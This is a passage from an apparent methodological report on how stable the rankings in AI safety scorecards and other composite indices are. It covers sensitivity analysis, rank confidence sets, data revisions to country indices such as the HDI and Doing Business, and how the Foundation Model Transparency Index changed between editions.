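The reversal formula has the same limitation as the search for the worst votes: it measures distance without regard to how far an indicator usually moves. A simple improvement is to divide the required revision by the typical size of a revision to that indicator, s_j:

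(S_A − S_B) / (w_j × s_j)

In the invented scorecard at the start of this section, B needs a 10-point rise in its refusal rate or a 25-point rise in its incident record to match A's score. If refusal rates typically change by 2 points after publication and incident records by 20, B needs five times the typical revision to its refusal rate, but only 1.25 times the typical revision to its incident record. A revision to the incident record is then more likely to erase A's lead, even though it has to be larger.

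Outsiders can't make this adjustment for the AI Safety Index because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so they don't know how much the reviewers disagree. The institute could publish the spread of grades in each domain without naming anyone. Google DeepMind's 0.01 margin above the C line means very little if reviewers typically differ by a full letter, but it is more meaningful if their grades are nearly unanimous.

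## Simulating many possible revisions at once

The reversal formula changes one value at a time, but revisions often affect several values at once. Between two editions, test teams may correct several benchmarks while late reports add to the incident record. A simulation draws many plausible sets of revisions and counts how often each rank changes.

### The procedure

Michaela Saisana, Andrea Saltelli and Stefano Tarantola set out the standard method for composite indices in *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis Techniques as Tools for the Quality Assessment of Composite Indicators* (2005). For a scorecard, the steps are:

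1. List the uncertain inputs, which can be data values or choices of method.
2. Give each input a probability distribution. A refusal rate of 88% might get a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points, and the choice between a weighted mean and a geometric mean might get a coin toss.
3. Draw one value for every input.
4. Rebuild the scorecard from those values, starting with normalisation.
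5. Store each developer's rank, then go back to step 3 a few thousand times.
6. Report each developer's rank interval, for instance from the 5th to the 95th percentile of its stored ranks, and the average shift in rank.

For one draw, the average shift is

(1/n) Σ_i |rank_0(i) − rank(i)|

where rank_0(i) is the published rank of developer i, rank(i) is its rank in that draw, and n is the number of developers.

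Saisana and her colleagues applied the method to the Technology Achievement Index, which the United Nations Development Programme published in 2001. The index combined eight indicators, such as patents and years of schooling, for 72 countries. They varied inputs such as the normalisation and the weights.

The simulation itself adds little error. With 1,000 draws, an event with a true probability of 5% will usually show up in 4% to 6% of them. More draws narrow that range but won't correct badly chosen distributions in step 2.

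### Which inputs matter most

The six steps are an uncertainty analysis, which measures how much the ranks vary. A sensitivity analysis then divides that variation among the inputs, so that makers know which ones to check first. The usual measures are Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. Let Y be the result of interest, such as a developer's score, and let X_i be one uncertain input. The first-order index is

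S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

This is the share of the variance in Y that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the true value of X_i. The total index is

T_i = E[Var(Y | all inputs except X_i)] / Var(Y)

The total index of an input X_i is the share of the variance in the composite score that would remain, on average, if someone learned the true value of every other input. It includes the effects that X_i has only in combination with other inputs.

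In the previous section's invented scorecard, A leads B by 79 to 74. Suppose B's refusal rate has an even chance of rising from 88 to 94, and its policy items have an independent even chance of rising from 60 to 70. Each revision adds 3 points to B's score, so B overtakes A only if both happen, which they do in a quarter of draws. Let Y be 1 when B is ahead and 0 otherwise. Each input has a first-order index of 1/3 and a total index of 2/3. The first-order indices add up to only 2/3 because the remaining third of Y's variance comes from the interaction between the two inputs.

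A computer can estimate an input's total index by redrawing that input while holding the others fixed. The index is half the mean squared change in Y, divided by the variance of Y. In the example, redrawing the refusal rate changes the order in a quarter of cases and the variance of Y is 3/16, so the index is again (1/2 × 1/4) / (3/16) = 2/3.

Scores are simpler than ranks. With a weighted mean, fixed limits and independent revisions, the inputs don't interact, and both indices for indicator j equal

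w_j² s_j² / Σ_k w_k² s_k²

where s_j is the standard deviation of the revisions to that indicator. If the typical revisions from the previous section, 2 points for refusal rates and 20 for incident records, are standard deviations and policy items don't change, incident records account for 94% of the variance in a developer's score. The makers would gain most from checking them, although they have the lowest weight.

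Ready-made software often doesn't simulate revisions to the data. *Sensitivity analysis*, a guide from FIND, a nonprofit that works on medical tests, describes an app that can vary whether to fill in missing values, whether to adjust outliers, how to aggregate, and what weights to use. In the guide's example, the aggregation rule matters most and the weights least. FIND concludes that a survey of experts to improve the weights might not be worth the effort. To compare that effort with the value of rechecking a benchmark, a scorecard maker would have to add the benchmark's possible revisions to the inputs being varied.

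### Estimating revisions from old data

Past revisions are the best guide to the distributions in step 2. For one indicator with N recorded revisions r, the two basic statistics are

mean revision = (1/N) Σ r

mean absolute revision = (1/N) Σ |r|

rOpenSci's *Revision Patterns and Statistics*, a guide to software for revision analysis, uses the first as a measure of bias, with a t-test of whether it differs from zero, and the second as a measure of size. They can diverge completely. If four revisions are +4, +4, +4 and +4, both statistics are 4. If they are +4, −4, +4 and −4, the mean revision is 0 and the mean absolute revision is still 4. In the first case, the simulation should raise current values by 4 and add almost no spread. In the second, it should leave the centre alone and draw errors in both directions. A simulation that used only the mean absolute revision would treat the two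 indicators alike.

The simulation may need two further adjustments. If earlier revisions were noise in the statistical sense, it should draw revised values for unusually high first figures from a distribution centred closer to the average. The simulated revisions should also match the age of the data. The OECD found that revisions to economic growth rates grow with the time since the first estimate. A benchmark result that testers have had a year to check should therefore get a narrower spread of simulated revisions than one published last week.

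The main obstacle is the small number of past revisions. The OECD (2018) could study 23 years of quarterly GDP for 33 countries, but the AI Safety Index has had only four editions, and its indicators changed between them. rjdverse warns that even where vintages exist, they may have too few periods in common to test anything. One remedy is to pool the revisions. *Unconditional properties of final revisions*, a chapter on government finance data, averages revisions over countries as well as periods, and a scorecard maker could similarly average over developers. Pooling assumes that the developers' revisions follow similar patterns, which is doubtful if only some companies contest their scores.

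### Shared and separate errors

A simulation also has to reproduce the correlations between developers' revisions. Suppose three developers score 80, 76 and 72 on a scorecard with fixed limits, and each score is equally likely to be 3 points too high or 3 points too low. There are eight equally likely combinations if the errors are independent, but only two if a single fault shifts all three scores in the same direction.

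| Developer | Published score | Ranks with independent errors | Ranks with a shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 80 | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| F | 76 | 1 to 3 | 2 |
| G | 72 | 2 to 3 | 3 |

With independent errors, the ranking differs from the published one in half of the combinations, and the average shift is a third of a place. With the shared error, the ranking never changes, even though each developer's own error is the same size in both cases.

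Errors can also be shared across the indicators for a single developer. A company that describes all its practices too favourably would score too high on many indicators at once. With k equally weighted indicators whose errors each have a standard deviation s, the error in the score has a standard deviation of

s / √k if the errors are independent, and s if they are identical

Rank intervals narrow when revisions are positively correlated between developers and widen when they are positively correlated within a developer. A scorecard maker who assumes that all revisions are independent ignores both effects, and the resulting errors may not cancel.

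The simplest way to keep the correlations is to draw a whole past round of revisions and apply every developer's revision together. If there are too few rounds, or if the developers have changed, the scorecard's makers can draw one shared error per benchmark and a separate error for each developer. The second method also suits Sobol indices, whose usual interpretation requires independent inputs, because the shared error becomes a separate input with its own index.

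### When there are no vintages

If earlier versions of the data aren't available, scorecard makers need another way to estimate the size of the errors. They can rerun a sample of the tests, give the same documents to a second reader, or use figures from experiments such as Zhang's, which reworded an AI judge's instructions. They can also simulate errors of several sizes and report the size at which ranks begin to change.

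The summer 2026 AI Safety Index shows how much the assumed correlations matter. Suppose, purely as an assumption, that each company's score in each of the six domains has an error with a standard deviation of 0.3, about one step on the grade scale. The chance of reversing the order of two neighbours can then be calculated directly from the bell curve:

| Neighbouring companies | Gap | Errors independent across domains | Same error in all of a company's domains |
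|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 0.38 | 1% | 19% |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 0.27 | 6% | 26% |
| Google DeepMind and Meta | 0.69 | Under 0.1% | 5% |
| Meta and Z.ai | 0.44 | 1% | 15% |
| Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | 0.01 | 48% | 49% |
| Alibaba Cloud and xAI | 0.22 | 10% | 30% |
| xAI and DeepSeek | 0.18 | 15% | 34% |
| DeepSeek and Mistral | 0.14 | 21% | 37% |

Both columns assume that different companies' errors are independent. If the reviewers were equally strict or lenient with everyone, no pair would change places. The figures for the lowest companies are rough, because a grade can't fall below 0.

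If errors were independent across domains, the 90% rank intervals would be first place only for Anthropic, second to third for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, fourth only for Meta, and fifth to seventh for Z.ai and Alibaba. These intervals are reliable only if the assumed standard deviation of 0.3 is about right. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have a 10% chance of changing places at a standard deviation of about 0.36 if a company's errors were independent across domains, but at only 0.15 if they were identical. Data on how far reviewers disagree would help to set the standard deviation, and data on whether a reviewer who is generous to a company in one domain is also generous to it in others would help to choose between treating errors as independent and treating them as identical.

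### Confidence sets for ranks

A simulated rank interval shows how far ranks would move if plausible errors were added to the published scores. The interval may not contain the true rank, because the published scores already contain errors.

If ten developers are equally safe, chance will still put one of them first in the published table. A simulation that starts from the published scores will keep that developer near the top in most draws, even though its lead was luck. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2021), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, prove that a common version of this method, the bootstrap, can fail in this way. The bootstrap resamples the original data, recalculates the ranks and takes their range. When more than two populations are tied, the chance that this range contains the true rank can fall below the intended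 level, and it tends towards zero as the number of populations grows.

Their alternative compares pairs. To find a 95% confidence set for one developer's rank, they estimate the difference between it and each competitor. They then calculate an interval for each difference, wide enough that all the intervals are right together with 95% probability. A competitor is clearly better if its whole interval lies on one side of zero, and clearly worse if it lies on the other. With n developers, the rank is between

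1 + (number clearly better) and n − (number clearly worse)

Mogstad and colleagues illustrate this with five American commuting zones, areas within which most residents live and work. The zones are ranked by a measure of how well children from poorer families do as adults:

| Zone | Estimate | Standard error | 95% confidence set for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linton | 0.608 | 0.014 | 1 |
| Gordon | 0.443 | 0.010 | 2 to 4 |
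| Trenton | 0.433 | 0.010 | 2 to 4 |
| Jordan | 0.413 | 0.050 | 2 to 5 |
| Albany | 0.331 | 0.002 | 4 to 5 |

At the chosen level of confidence, Trenton is below Linton and above Albany, but the data don't show whether it is above or below Gordon or Jordan. Albany has by far the most precise estimate, but its rank is uncertain because Jordan's estimate is so imprecise.

The method offers three guarantees, and a scorecard maker has to choose the one that fits the claim. A marginal set covers the rank of one developer, chosen in advance, with 95% probability. Simultaneous sets cover the ranks of all developers at once with 95% probability, so they are at least as wide as marginal sets. A third set contains every developer that truly belongs in the top τ. In the example, only Linton could be the best zone, but four of the five could be in the top two. A newspaper that reports a whole league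 table needs simultaneous sets, while a buyer who wants a shortlist of the three safest developers needs the third set.

In simulations from *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), bootstrap intervals covered the true ranks 98% of the time without ties but only 66% of the time with them. Intervals based on comparing pairs covered the true ranks 98% of the time even with ties. Near-ties cause the same problem for the bootstrap, so it can affect rankings of AI developers even if exact ties between their true scores are unlikely. Z.ai and Alibaba, for example, are 0.01 apart.

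The method still works when errors are correlated, provided that the user includes the correlations. *csranks* (Morgen and Wilhelm, 2024) presents software that calculates the sets from the scores and a covariance matrix, which records the errors' variances and how the errors move together. An example on RDocumentation enters only the variances of countries' school test scores, so it treats the countries' errors as independent. That assumption would be a poor default for AI models that have answered the same questions. In Zhang's experiment, ignoring the correlation would have more than tripled the standard deviation of the gap between GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet.

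Users also have to decide which parts of the data could have been different. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) compared 15 language models on MMLU, using 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the instructions. When every answer was treated as a separate observation, the models were clearly distinguishable. Treating the wordings as a sample from all possible wordings gave similar results. But when the 57 subjects were treated as a sample from all possible subjects, the intervals overlapped, and three models could have ranked fourth. The average difference between any two models was the same in all three analyses, and only its estimated uncertainty changed.

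For a scorecard, the second choice would suit possible changes to the wording of the tests, and the third would suit possible replacement of whole topics. An average over a few benchmarks gives little basis for predicting the effect of a new one. The method in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* can predict a model's rank on a new task, but with N existing tasks, it gives a useful interval only if the error rate allowed for differences between tasks is at least 2/(N + 1). HELM Safety has five benchmarks, so that rate would be at least a third, and the interval's guaranteed chance of containing a model's rank on a sixth benchmark would be at most 67%, even before allowing for errors within each benchmark.

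Confidence sets account only for the errors included in the covariance matrix. A standard error calculated from the marks, for example, does not include the effect of an undetected mistake in the answer key. Scorecard makers who know from earlier vintages of the data how large such mistakes tend to be can add that uncertainty to the matrix, or shift the scores if the mistakes have a known direction.

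### What two AI indices tested

Published robustness tests are available for two AI indices from 2026. They show what index makers test, but they don't measure how stable a ranking of AI companies is, because both indices rank countries.

The Global Index on Responsible AI ranks 135 countries on how well they govern AI, with an emphasis on human rights. Its 38 indicators form three pillars, weighted 0.6 for AI policy, 0.1 for civil society involvement and 0.3 for wider conditions such as the rule of law. The audit in *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) used an adapted version of COIN, a tool from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, to produce 47 rankings. Combining seven normalisation methods, three sets of weights and two aggregation rules gave 42 of these, and methods that use only ranks or pairwise comparisons gave the other five.

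Geometric means changed the ranks most, especially when combined with equal weights, because many countries have zeros on some indicators. The published rank intervals exclude those results. They use only the 15 rankings based on arithmetic means and linear normalisation, and they drop each country's highest and lowest rank. Adeleke and colleagues argue that this matches the method they had chosen, but it also makes the intervals little help in judging whether arithmetic means were the right choice.

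Even among the linear rankings, about 35% of countries moved by more than ten places. Norway was always first, but China, ranked 42nd, had an interval from 40th to 72nd, and South Africa, ranked 77th, had one from 48th to 79th. Leaving out a single indicator changed the rankings far less. Removing the most influential one, the share of low-carbon energy, moved countries by 34 places in total, an average of a quarter of a place each.

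The audit tested the data only for the effect of missing values. It compared rankings with and without estimates for those values. Most countries moved little, but Antigua and Barbuda and the State of Palestine moved by ten places or more. The audit did not vary the recorded values, so the intervals do not account for a misread policy or a late correction from a data supplier.

*The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) comes closer to testing its data. It scores 31 jurisdictions on how prepared they are for the possibility that AI systems have feelings. Language models score each jurisdiction in six categories, experts review the scores, and a weighted mean determines the jurisdiction's tier, with boundaries at 20, 40, 60 and 80 points. Rost tried several sets of weights and compared the rankings with the original by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated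 ones. Equal weights gave a correlation of 0.995, and one jurisdiction changed tier. An extreme scheme, with 30% each for research and institutional flexibility and 10% for each of the other four categories, still gave 0.957, but ten jurisdictions changed tier.

The two results are compatible because rank correlation doesn't depend on the level of the scores. If every jurisdiction gained five points, the correlation would be 1 and nine jurisdictions would move up a tier. The extreme scheme had a similar effect because it put more weight on the two highest-scoring categories, which raised the average by about seven points.

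Ranks can also change noticeably when the correlation is high. With 31 jurisdictions, a correlation of 0.957 corresponds to a typical shift of about 2.6 places. On a scorecard with nine companies, swapping first and second place gives a correlation of 0.983. Swapping four separate pairs of neighbours moves eight of the nine companies and still gives 0.933. Scorecard makers who report a rank correlation should also report how many leaders, grades or tiers changed.

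Rost also repeated the scoring. For the 15 jurisdictions with at least three runs, the standard deviation between runs averaged 4.39 points. The Netherlands' scores ranged from 30.4 to 50.3. Its published score of 32.35 put it 19th, while its highest score would have put it first. The repeated runs directly measure noise in the inputs, but Rost did not use them to calculate rank intervals.

Rost concludes that the tiers are the right level of precision, since small differences in rank may be noise. But 18 of the 31 jurisdictions are within 4.39 points of a tier boundary. If every score had an independent, bell-shaped error of that size, a new run would move about six jurisdictions into another tier. That estimate may be too high, because expert review could have removed some noise from the published scores. Rost says the United States kept its tier in every run, but its reported range of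 38.5 to 50.3 crosses the tier boundary at 40.

Some totals in the published table also don't match its category scores. Applying the stated weights to France's six category scores gives 39.95, just below the boundary, but its published total is 40.45, just above it. The same calculation gives the United States 43.5 instead of 45.25, which would put it behind Japan. Rost attributes such differences to rounding, but rounding category scores to whole numbers can change a total by at most half a point, which is too little to explain the 1.75-point gap for the United States. The category scores and totals may come from different rounds of scoring, in which case France's tier depends on which round a reader uses.

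## What revisions did to long-running country indices

AI safety scorecards are too new to have much revision history, so simulations of them rely on guesses about the size of revisions. Country indices are older, and anyone with past editions can compare the values first published with the revised ones. Researchers have made this comparison for the Human Development Index, the World Bank's Doing Business ranking and the American index of leading economic indicators.

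### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) launched the Human Development Index in 1990. Up to 2006, the index averaged scaled indicators of health, education and income into a score between 0 and 1. The UNDP then labelled countries as having low (below 0.5), medium (0.5 to 0.8) or high human development. The label could have direct consequences, such as the drug company Merck offering discounts of up to 90% in "low" countries and 75% in "medium" ones.

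Wolff, Chong and Auffhammer (2011), in *Classification, Detection and Consequences of Data Error*, separated the effect of revised data from the effect of a revised formula. They copied the original figures by hand from the UNDP's annual reports and obtained the revised figures from the UNDP in 2006. For each of 99 countries, they calculated the index for a given year twice, using the formula in force that year, once with the original data and once with the revised data. The difference is a data revision in the narrow sense. The variance of a country's revisions is then

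σ_i² = Σ_t [h_t(x_it) − h_t(x′_it)]² / (T − 1)

where h_t is the formula in force in year t, x_it is the original data for country i, x′_it is the revised data, and T is the number of years. The standard deviation σ_i averaged 0.026, and ranged from 0.004 for the United States to 0.069 for Syria. Richer countries generally had smaller revisions.

To measure the effect of the formula, they instead held the revised data fixed and compared the three formulas the UNDP had used. The average standard deviation across the formulas was 0.072. Formula changes accounted for 86% of the combined variance and data revisions for 14%.

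Wolff and colleagues then estimated how many countries had the wrong label in 2006:

| Source of error | Share of countries with the wrong label | Type of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Data revisions | 11% | Expected number from a bell curve |
| Formula changes | 21% | Expected number from a bell curve |
| Thresholds that the UNDP did not adjust | 34% | Count of countries |

For the first two rows, they assumed that each country's true score lies somewhere on a bell curve around its published score H. For a "medium" country, the probability of a wrong label is

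Φ((0.5 − H) / σ) + 1 − Φ((0.8 − H) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The first term is the chance that the country belongs in the low group, and the rest is the chance that it belongs in the high group. Distance from a threshold often matters more than the size of the error. South Africa's revisions had a standard deviation of 0.07, one of the largest, but its score of 0.65 was in the middle of the range, so its chance of a wrong label was only 2.8%. Brazil's revisions had a standard deviation of about 0.02, but it scored 0.79 and had a 37% chance. Adding up the probabilities for all 99 countries gives 10.4 wrong labels from data revisions. The total was as high as that partly because many countries' scores had come to cluster around 0.5 and 0.8.

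The 34% results from the UNDP changing its formula but keeping the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8, not from faulty data. In 1990, the countries closest to the lower threshold were Morocco and Egypt, with 0.49 and 0.50. Under the formula introduced in 1999, their 1990 scores would have been 0.54 and 0.56, so Wolff and colleagues moved the threshold to 0.55. The same procedure lowered the upper threshold to 0.70. They counted every country between an old threshold and its replacement as misclassified. This is a reasonable way to preserve the original meaning of the labels, but other methods give different results. A referee proposed keeping as many countries as possible in their original groups, which would have put the thresholds at 0.62 and 0.76.

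Wolff and colleagues also simulated the 2006 ranking 10,000 times, adding a random error to every country's score. The average country moved nine places. Those errors reflected both data revisions and formula changes. If ranks move roughly in proportion to the errors, data revisions alone would have moved the average country three or four places.

The nine places are probably an overestimate, even for the combined error. The simulation used a separate variance for each country but no shared error, whereas a change of formula affects similar countries in similar ways. The 1999 formula raised scores near 0.5 by about 0.05 and lowered scores near 0.8 by about 0.10, so countries with similar ranks tended to move together.

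Revisions to the three components were almost uncorrelated. In developing countries, each component's revisions had a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.03. If they were independent, revisions to the average would have a standard deviation of 0.014, close to the actual 0.015. Averaging therefore hid some very large corrections, including one to Mongolia's education score that equaled a quarter of the scale.

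The UNDP has also recalculated past scores. From 1999, its reports included scores going back to 1975, but those scores kept changing. Portugal's score for 1975 was 0.73 in the 2000 report, below Venezuela's, and 0.79 in the 2006 report, well above Venezuela's. The formula was the same in both reports, so the whole change came from data revised 25 years or more after 1975. Subtracting Portugal's 1975 score in the 2000 report from its score for a later year in the 2006 report would mix data vintages and count the 0.06 correction as development.

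Wolff and colleagues consider their 11% estimate conservative because it covers at most 16 years of revisions. They also treat the 2006 data as correct, although later revisions could change those figures again.

### Doing Business

The World Bank's *Doing Business* reports ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. In December 2020, the bank published corrections to two editions after staff alleged that managers had put "undue pressure" on them to alter the results, according to Taipei Times (2020).

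| Country | Edition | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | 78 | 85 |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | 34 | 28 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | 62 | 63 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | 16 | 16 |

The correction lowered China's score from 65.3 to 64.5 and its rank from 78th to 85th. The rank fell this far because countries in the middle of the table were, on average, only about 0.11 points apart. The World Bank kept all other countries' published data fixed when it calculated the corrected rank, according to the review quoted in Udayavani's *WB comes out with corrected Doing Business rankings*, so this is a one-at-a-time analysis. The correction also moved seven other countries up one place each without any change to their data. China had ranked 78th the year before too, so the published table showed no change in its rank, while the corrected table shows a seven-place decline.

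Swarajya's *World Bank revises down China's ease of doing business 2018 ranking* reports that China's faulty indicators were those for starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. Azerbaijan's score was too low, so the irregular changes did not all favour the countries concerned.

Saudi Arabia fell only one place in the ranking but was no longer the most improved economy. The correction would have put Azerbaijan among the ten most improved. A list of improvers is more sensitive to revisions than a ranking because it uses the difference between two years' scores. If a country's score rises from 60 to 64 and a correction lowers the 64 to 62, the score falls by about 3% but the improvement falls by half. Journalists who report the biggest movers between two editions of an AI scorecard are therefore reporting the figures that a correction is most likely to change.

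ThePrint reports that the World Bank called the data changes irregular because staff had made them outside the proper review process and the published method did not justify them. The reviewers looked at every change made to the five editions from 2016 to 2020 after staff circulated the data within the bank and before publication. Comparing each published edition with an earlier version the public had never seen is a good way to find late interference, but it would have missed errors already in the circulated data.

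The bank then hired a law firm to investigate how the changes came about. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) reported to the bank's board on 15 September 2021 in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*. According to niepelt.ch's summary, *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*, China ranked 85th in the days before publication, and staff tried to raise its rank in several ways, including adding data for Hong Kong. The law firm alleged that Kristalina Georgieva, then the bank's chief executive, became directly involved when those attempts failed. Georgieva said she disagreed fundamentally with the findings about her role.

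The World Bank discontinued its ease of doing business rankings the day after the law firm submitted its report (Khusoko, *World Bank discontinues ease of doing business report*, 2021).

Simulations usually assume that errors are as likely to raise a score as to lower it. China's case doesn't fit that assumption if, as the law firm alleged, people changed the data to reach a particular rank. Such changes are most likely where a small change in the data would improve the rank, which is also where a ranking is least robust. A simulation based on ordinary past corrections would therefore underestimate the risk.

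### The index of leading economic indicators

The US index of leading economic indicators is a composite of about ten monthly series, such as new claims for unemployment insurance, housing permits and share prices, that tend to change direction before the rest of the economy does. The Commerce Department published it until 1995, when the Conference Board, a business research organisation, took over.

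*Forecasting with Real-Time Macroeconomic Data* (Croushore, 2005) shows that in the September 1974 vintage, ten months after a US recession began in November 1973, the index was still rising fairly steadily. In the December 1989 vintage, the index for those same months predicts the recession well. Someone who judged the index by its record in 1989 would have credited it with a warning that was not in the data available at the time.

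Economists had usually tested the index on revised figures. Diebold and Rudebusch (1991), in *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, instead used the provisional and partly revised figures that forecasters had at the time. They asked whether the index improves on a simple forecast of industrial production from its own past. In outline, the forecasting equation is

y_t = a + Σ_k b_k y_(t−k) + Σ_k c_k L_(t−k) + e_t

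where y_t is industrial production in month t, L is the leading index, k counts the months back, and e_t is the forecast error. The simple forecast leaves out the terms with L. If including them makes the errors smaller for months that were not used to estimate the equation, the index is useful. Diebold and Rudebusch found that forecasts were substantially worse with the figures available at the time than with revised ones.

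A revised index has two advantages over the original. Its inputs are more accurate, because statisticians have since received late reports and corrected mistakes. Its makers may also have changed the list of inputs and their weights after seeing which series had fallen before past recessions. For the 1973 recession, Croushore considers the changes in method more important than the revised data.

The second advantage can arise even if none of the inputs has any predictive value. Suppose that the makers have K useless series, each with an even chance of falling before any given recession. After n recessions, the expected number of series that fell before every one of them is

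K / 2^n

If 40 series each have an even chance of falling before any given recession, on average five will fall before all three recessions by chance. An index built from those five would have a perfect record, but each series would still have only an even chance of falling before the next recession.

Whether the makers of the real index selected its inputs this way is disputed. McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2003) argue in *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index* that the makers replaced series mainly because better data had become available, an old series had deteriorated or research had produced new findings. They also compared forecasts made with the index as published and with a version that kept a fixed list of inputs. The index improved forecasts even when its inputs changed, so they conclude that those changes don't explain the earlier failure. Both worked for the Conference Board,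 which had an interest in the result. But they also report some evidence of such selection, since the new list of inputs adopted in 1996 removed two false alarms from the index's history.

McGuckin and Ozyildirim forecast growth in the Conference Board's own index of current economic conditions over one to six months, while Diebold and Rudebusch forecast industrial production. The choice of target seems to matter. Heij, van Dijk and Groenen (2009) found that the leading index helped to forecast growth in industrial production in real time. But simple forecasts of the current conditions index from its own past were not significantly less accurate than forecasts that used the leading index. The two earlier papers would lead one to expect nearly the opposite.

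A flaw in the original test may explain part of the disagreement. Robertson and Tallman (1998), in *Data Vintages and Measuring Forecast Model Performance*, note that Diebold and Rudebusch took the leading index from data published at the time but past industrial production from revised data. The simple forecast therefore used information that no forecaster had at the time, which made it harder to beat. *Real-time macroeconomic forecasting with leading indicators* (2011) finds that mixing data in this way hides the index's predictive value, which was significant for industrial production between 1989 and 2009. Robertson and Tallman also found that the index helped to forecast GDP growth in real time.

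The later work suggests that the index was probably of some use to forecasters, but it doesn't validate the 1974 figures. It also shows that researchers who mix data vintages can either overstate or understate the index's usefulness.

### What carries over to AI scorecards

The leading index offers the most direct lesson for testing whether low scores on an AI safety scorecard predict serious incidents. A fair test uses the scores that were public before the incidents. If the makers later added an indicator because of those incidents and recalculated the old scores, the new scores would seem to have predicted the incidents. The AI Safety Index added an indicator on major safety incidents in its summer 2026 edition, so a recalculated series that included it would be a poor basis for such a test.

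The same care applies to any predictor the scorecard is compared with, such as a company's number of incidents in the previous year. If the researcher takes that number from today's records, it includes incidents that became public later, which gives it the same unfair advantage that past industrial production had in 1991. For the incidents being predicted, however, the latest and fullest count is usually the right one, because the aim is to predict what the companies' systems went on to do.

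The Human Development Index suggests that changes of method can outweigh corrections to the data. AI scorecards might well follow the same pattern, since their makers still change indicators often, but their data may also be worse. National statistical offices measure life expectancy by long-established procedures, whereas an AI judge's verdicts can change by tens of percentage points with the wording of its instructions, as in Zhang's experiment. A simulation of an AI scorecard therefore shouldn't use the figure of 0.026 for a typical revision, even after rescaling.

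Nor is there enough history to calculate a replacement. If revisions follow a bell curve and are independent, the relative error in a standard deviation estimated from n revisions is about

1 / √(2n)

With 12 years of revisions, the error is about 20%. If the Future of Life Institute had corrected the data behind the first three editions of its AI Safety Index, a company in all three would have three revisions, and the error would be about 40%.

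China lost seven places over a 0.8-point change because many countries had almost the same score. Large shifts in rank are less likely in the AI Safety Index because it has only nine companies, and most have scores far from those ranked next to them. Their letter grades could change more easily, since five of the nine are within 0.05 points of a likely grade boundary, which puts them in Brazil's position rather than South Africa's.

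Wolff and colleagues could isolate the effect of data revisions because they could put either set of figures into the UNDP's formula. The same calculation would work for a checklist such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index, if its makers kept the old data. Grades awarded by experts have no formula to rerun, but the World Bank's review suggests a partial substitute. Scorecard makers could save the evidence and grades as they stood when reviewers finished, then publish every change made before release, with the reason for each. This would not show how reviewers would have judged corrected evidence, but it would expose late changes that favoured a particular company.

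AI also changes faster than countries do. A correction to Portugal's 1975 score was still of interest in 2006, because people study development over decades. A correction to an AI model's test result may arrive after its developer has replaced the model, too late for anyone who used the score to choose a product. Rapid change also makes a given revision smaller relative to the real change. On SWE-bench Pro, the best score rose by 57 points in eight months, so a five-point correction would hardly alter the trend. It could still change which of two competing models ranked first, because both developers were improving at the same time and the gap between their models could be much smaller than the progress either had made.

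## Comparing successive editions of an AI safety scorecard

A new edition of a scorecard usually makes news for who has risen or fallen since the last one, but the test itself has often changed too. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index recorded a steep fall in openness between 2024 and 2025, and in the AI Safety Index, Meta overtook xAI between December 2025 and July 2026. Both indexes had also changed some indicators, added companies and received evidence from a different set of companies. The published figures allow only part of the arithmetic needed to separate these effects from real changes.

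### A 17-point fall in transparency

The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 57.93 out of 100 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe this as a reversal of the previous year's progress. They acknowledge that new indicators, different companies and different ways of gathering information may have contributed. To control for the change of companies, they also look at the nine that appear in both editions:

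| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Author of the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | Researchers |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | Researchers |

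(The 2024 scores of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and AI21 Labs follow from the published changes.)

These nine averaged 55.3 in 2024 and 49.2 in 2025, a fall of 6.1 points. The rest of the fall comes from companies that left or joined:

| Step | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 developers in 2024 | 57.9 | |
| Remove the five that left | 55.3 | −2.6 |
| Use the 2025 scores of the other nine | 49.2 | −6.1 |
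| Add the four newcomers | 40.7 | −8.5 |

The five that left had averaged 62.6, and one of them had the top score in 2024, 85. The newcomers scored low. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists DeepSeek at 32, Alibaba at 26, and xAI and the image company Midjourney at 14 each. Nearly two thirds of the 17-point fall therefore comes from the change in who was listed.

### Companies that stopped reporting

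The researchers also changed the rule for including companies. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) scored only the 14 developers, out of 19 asked, that wrote a report covering all 100 indicators. A year later, only seven of 23 companies agreed to write one. The researchers then wrote reports for six others themselves, using public information.

Under the 2024 rule, the 2025 edition would have covered only the seven companies that wrote their own reports. These companies averaged 54.1, so the headline average would have fallen by about four points instead of 17. The same seven had averaged 56.0 the year before, so their average fell by 1.9 points.

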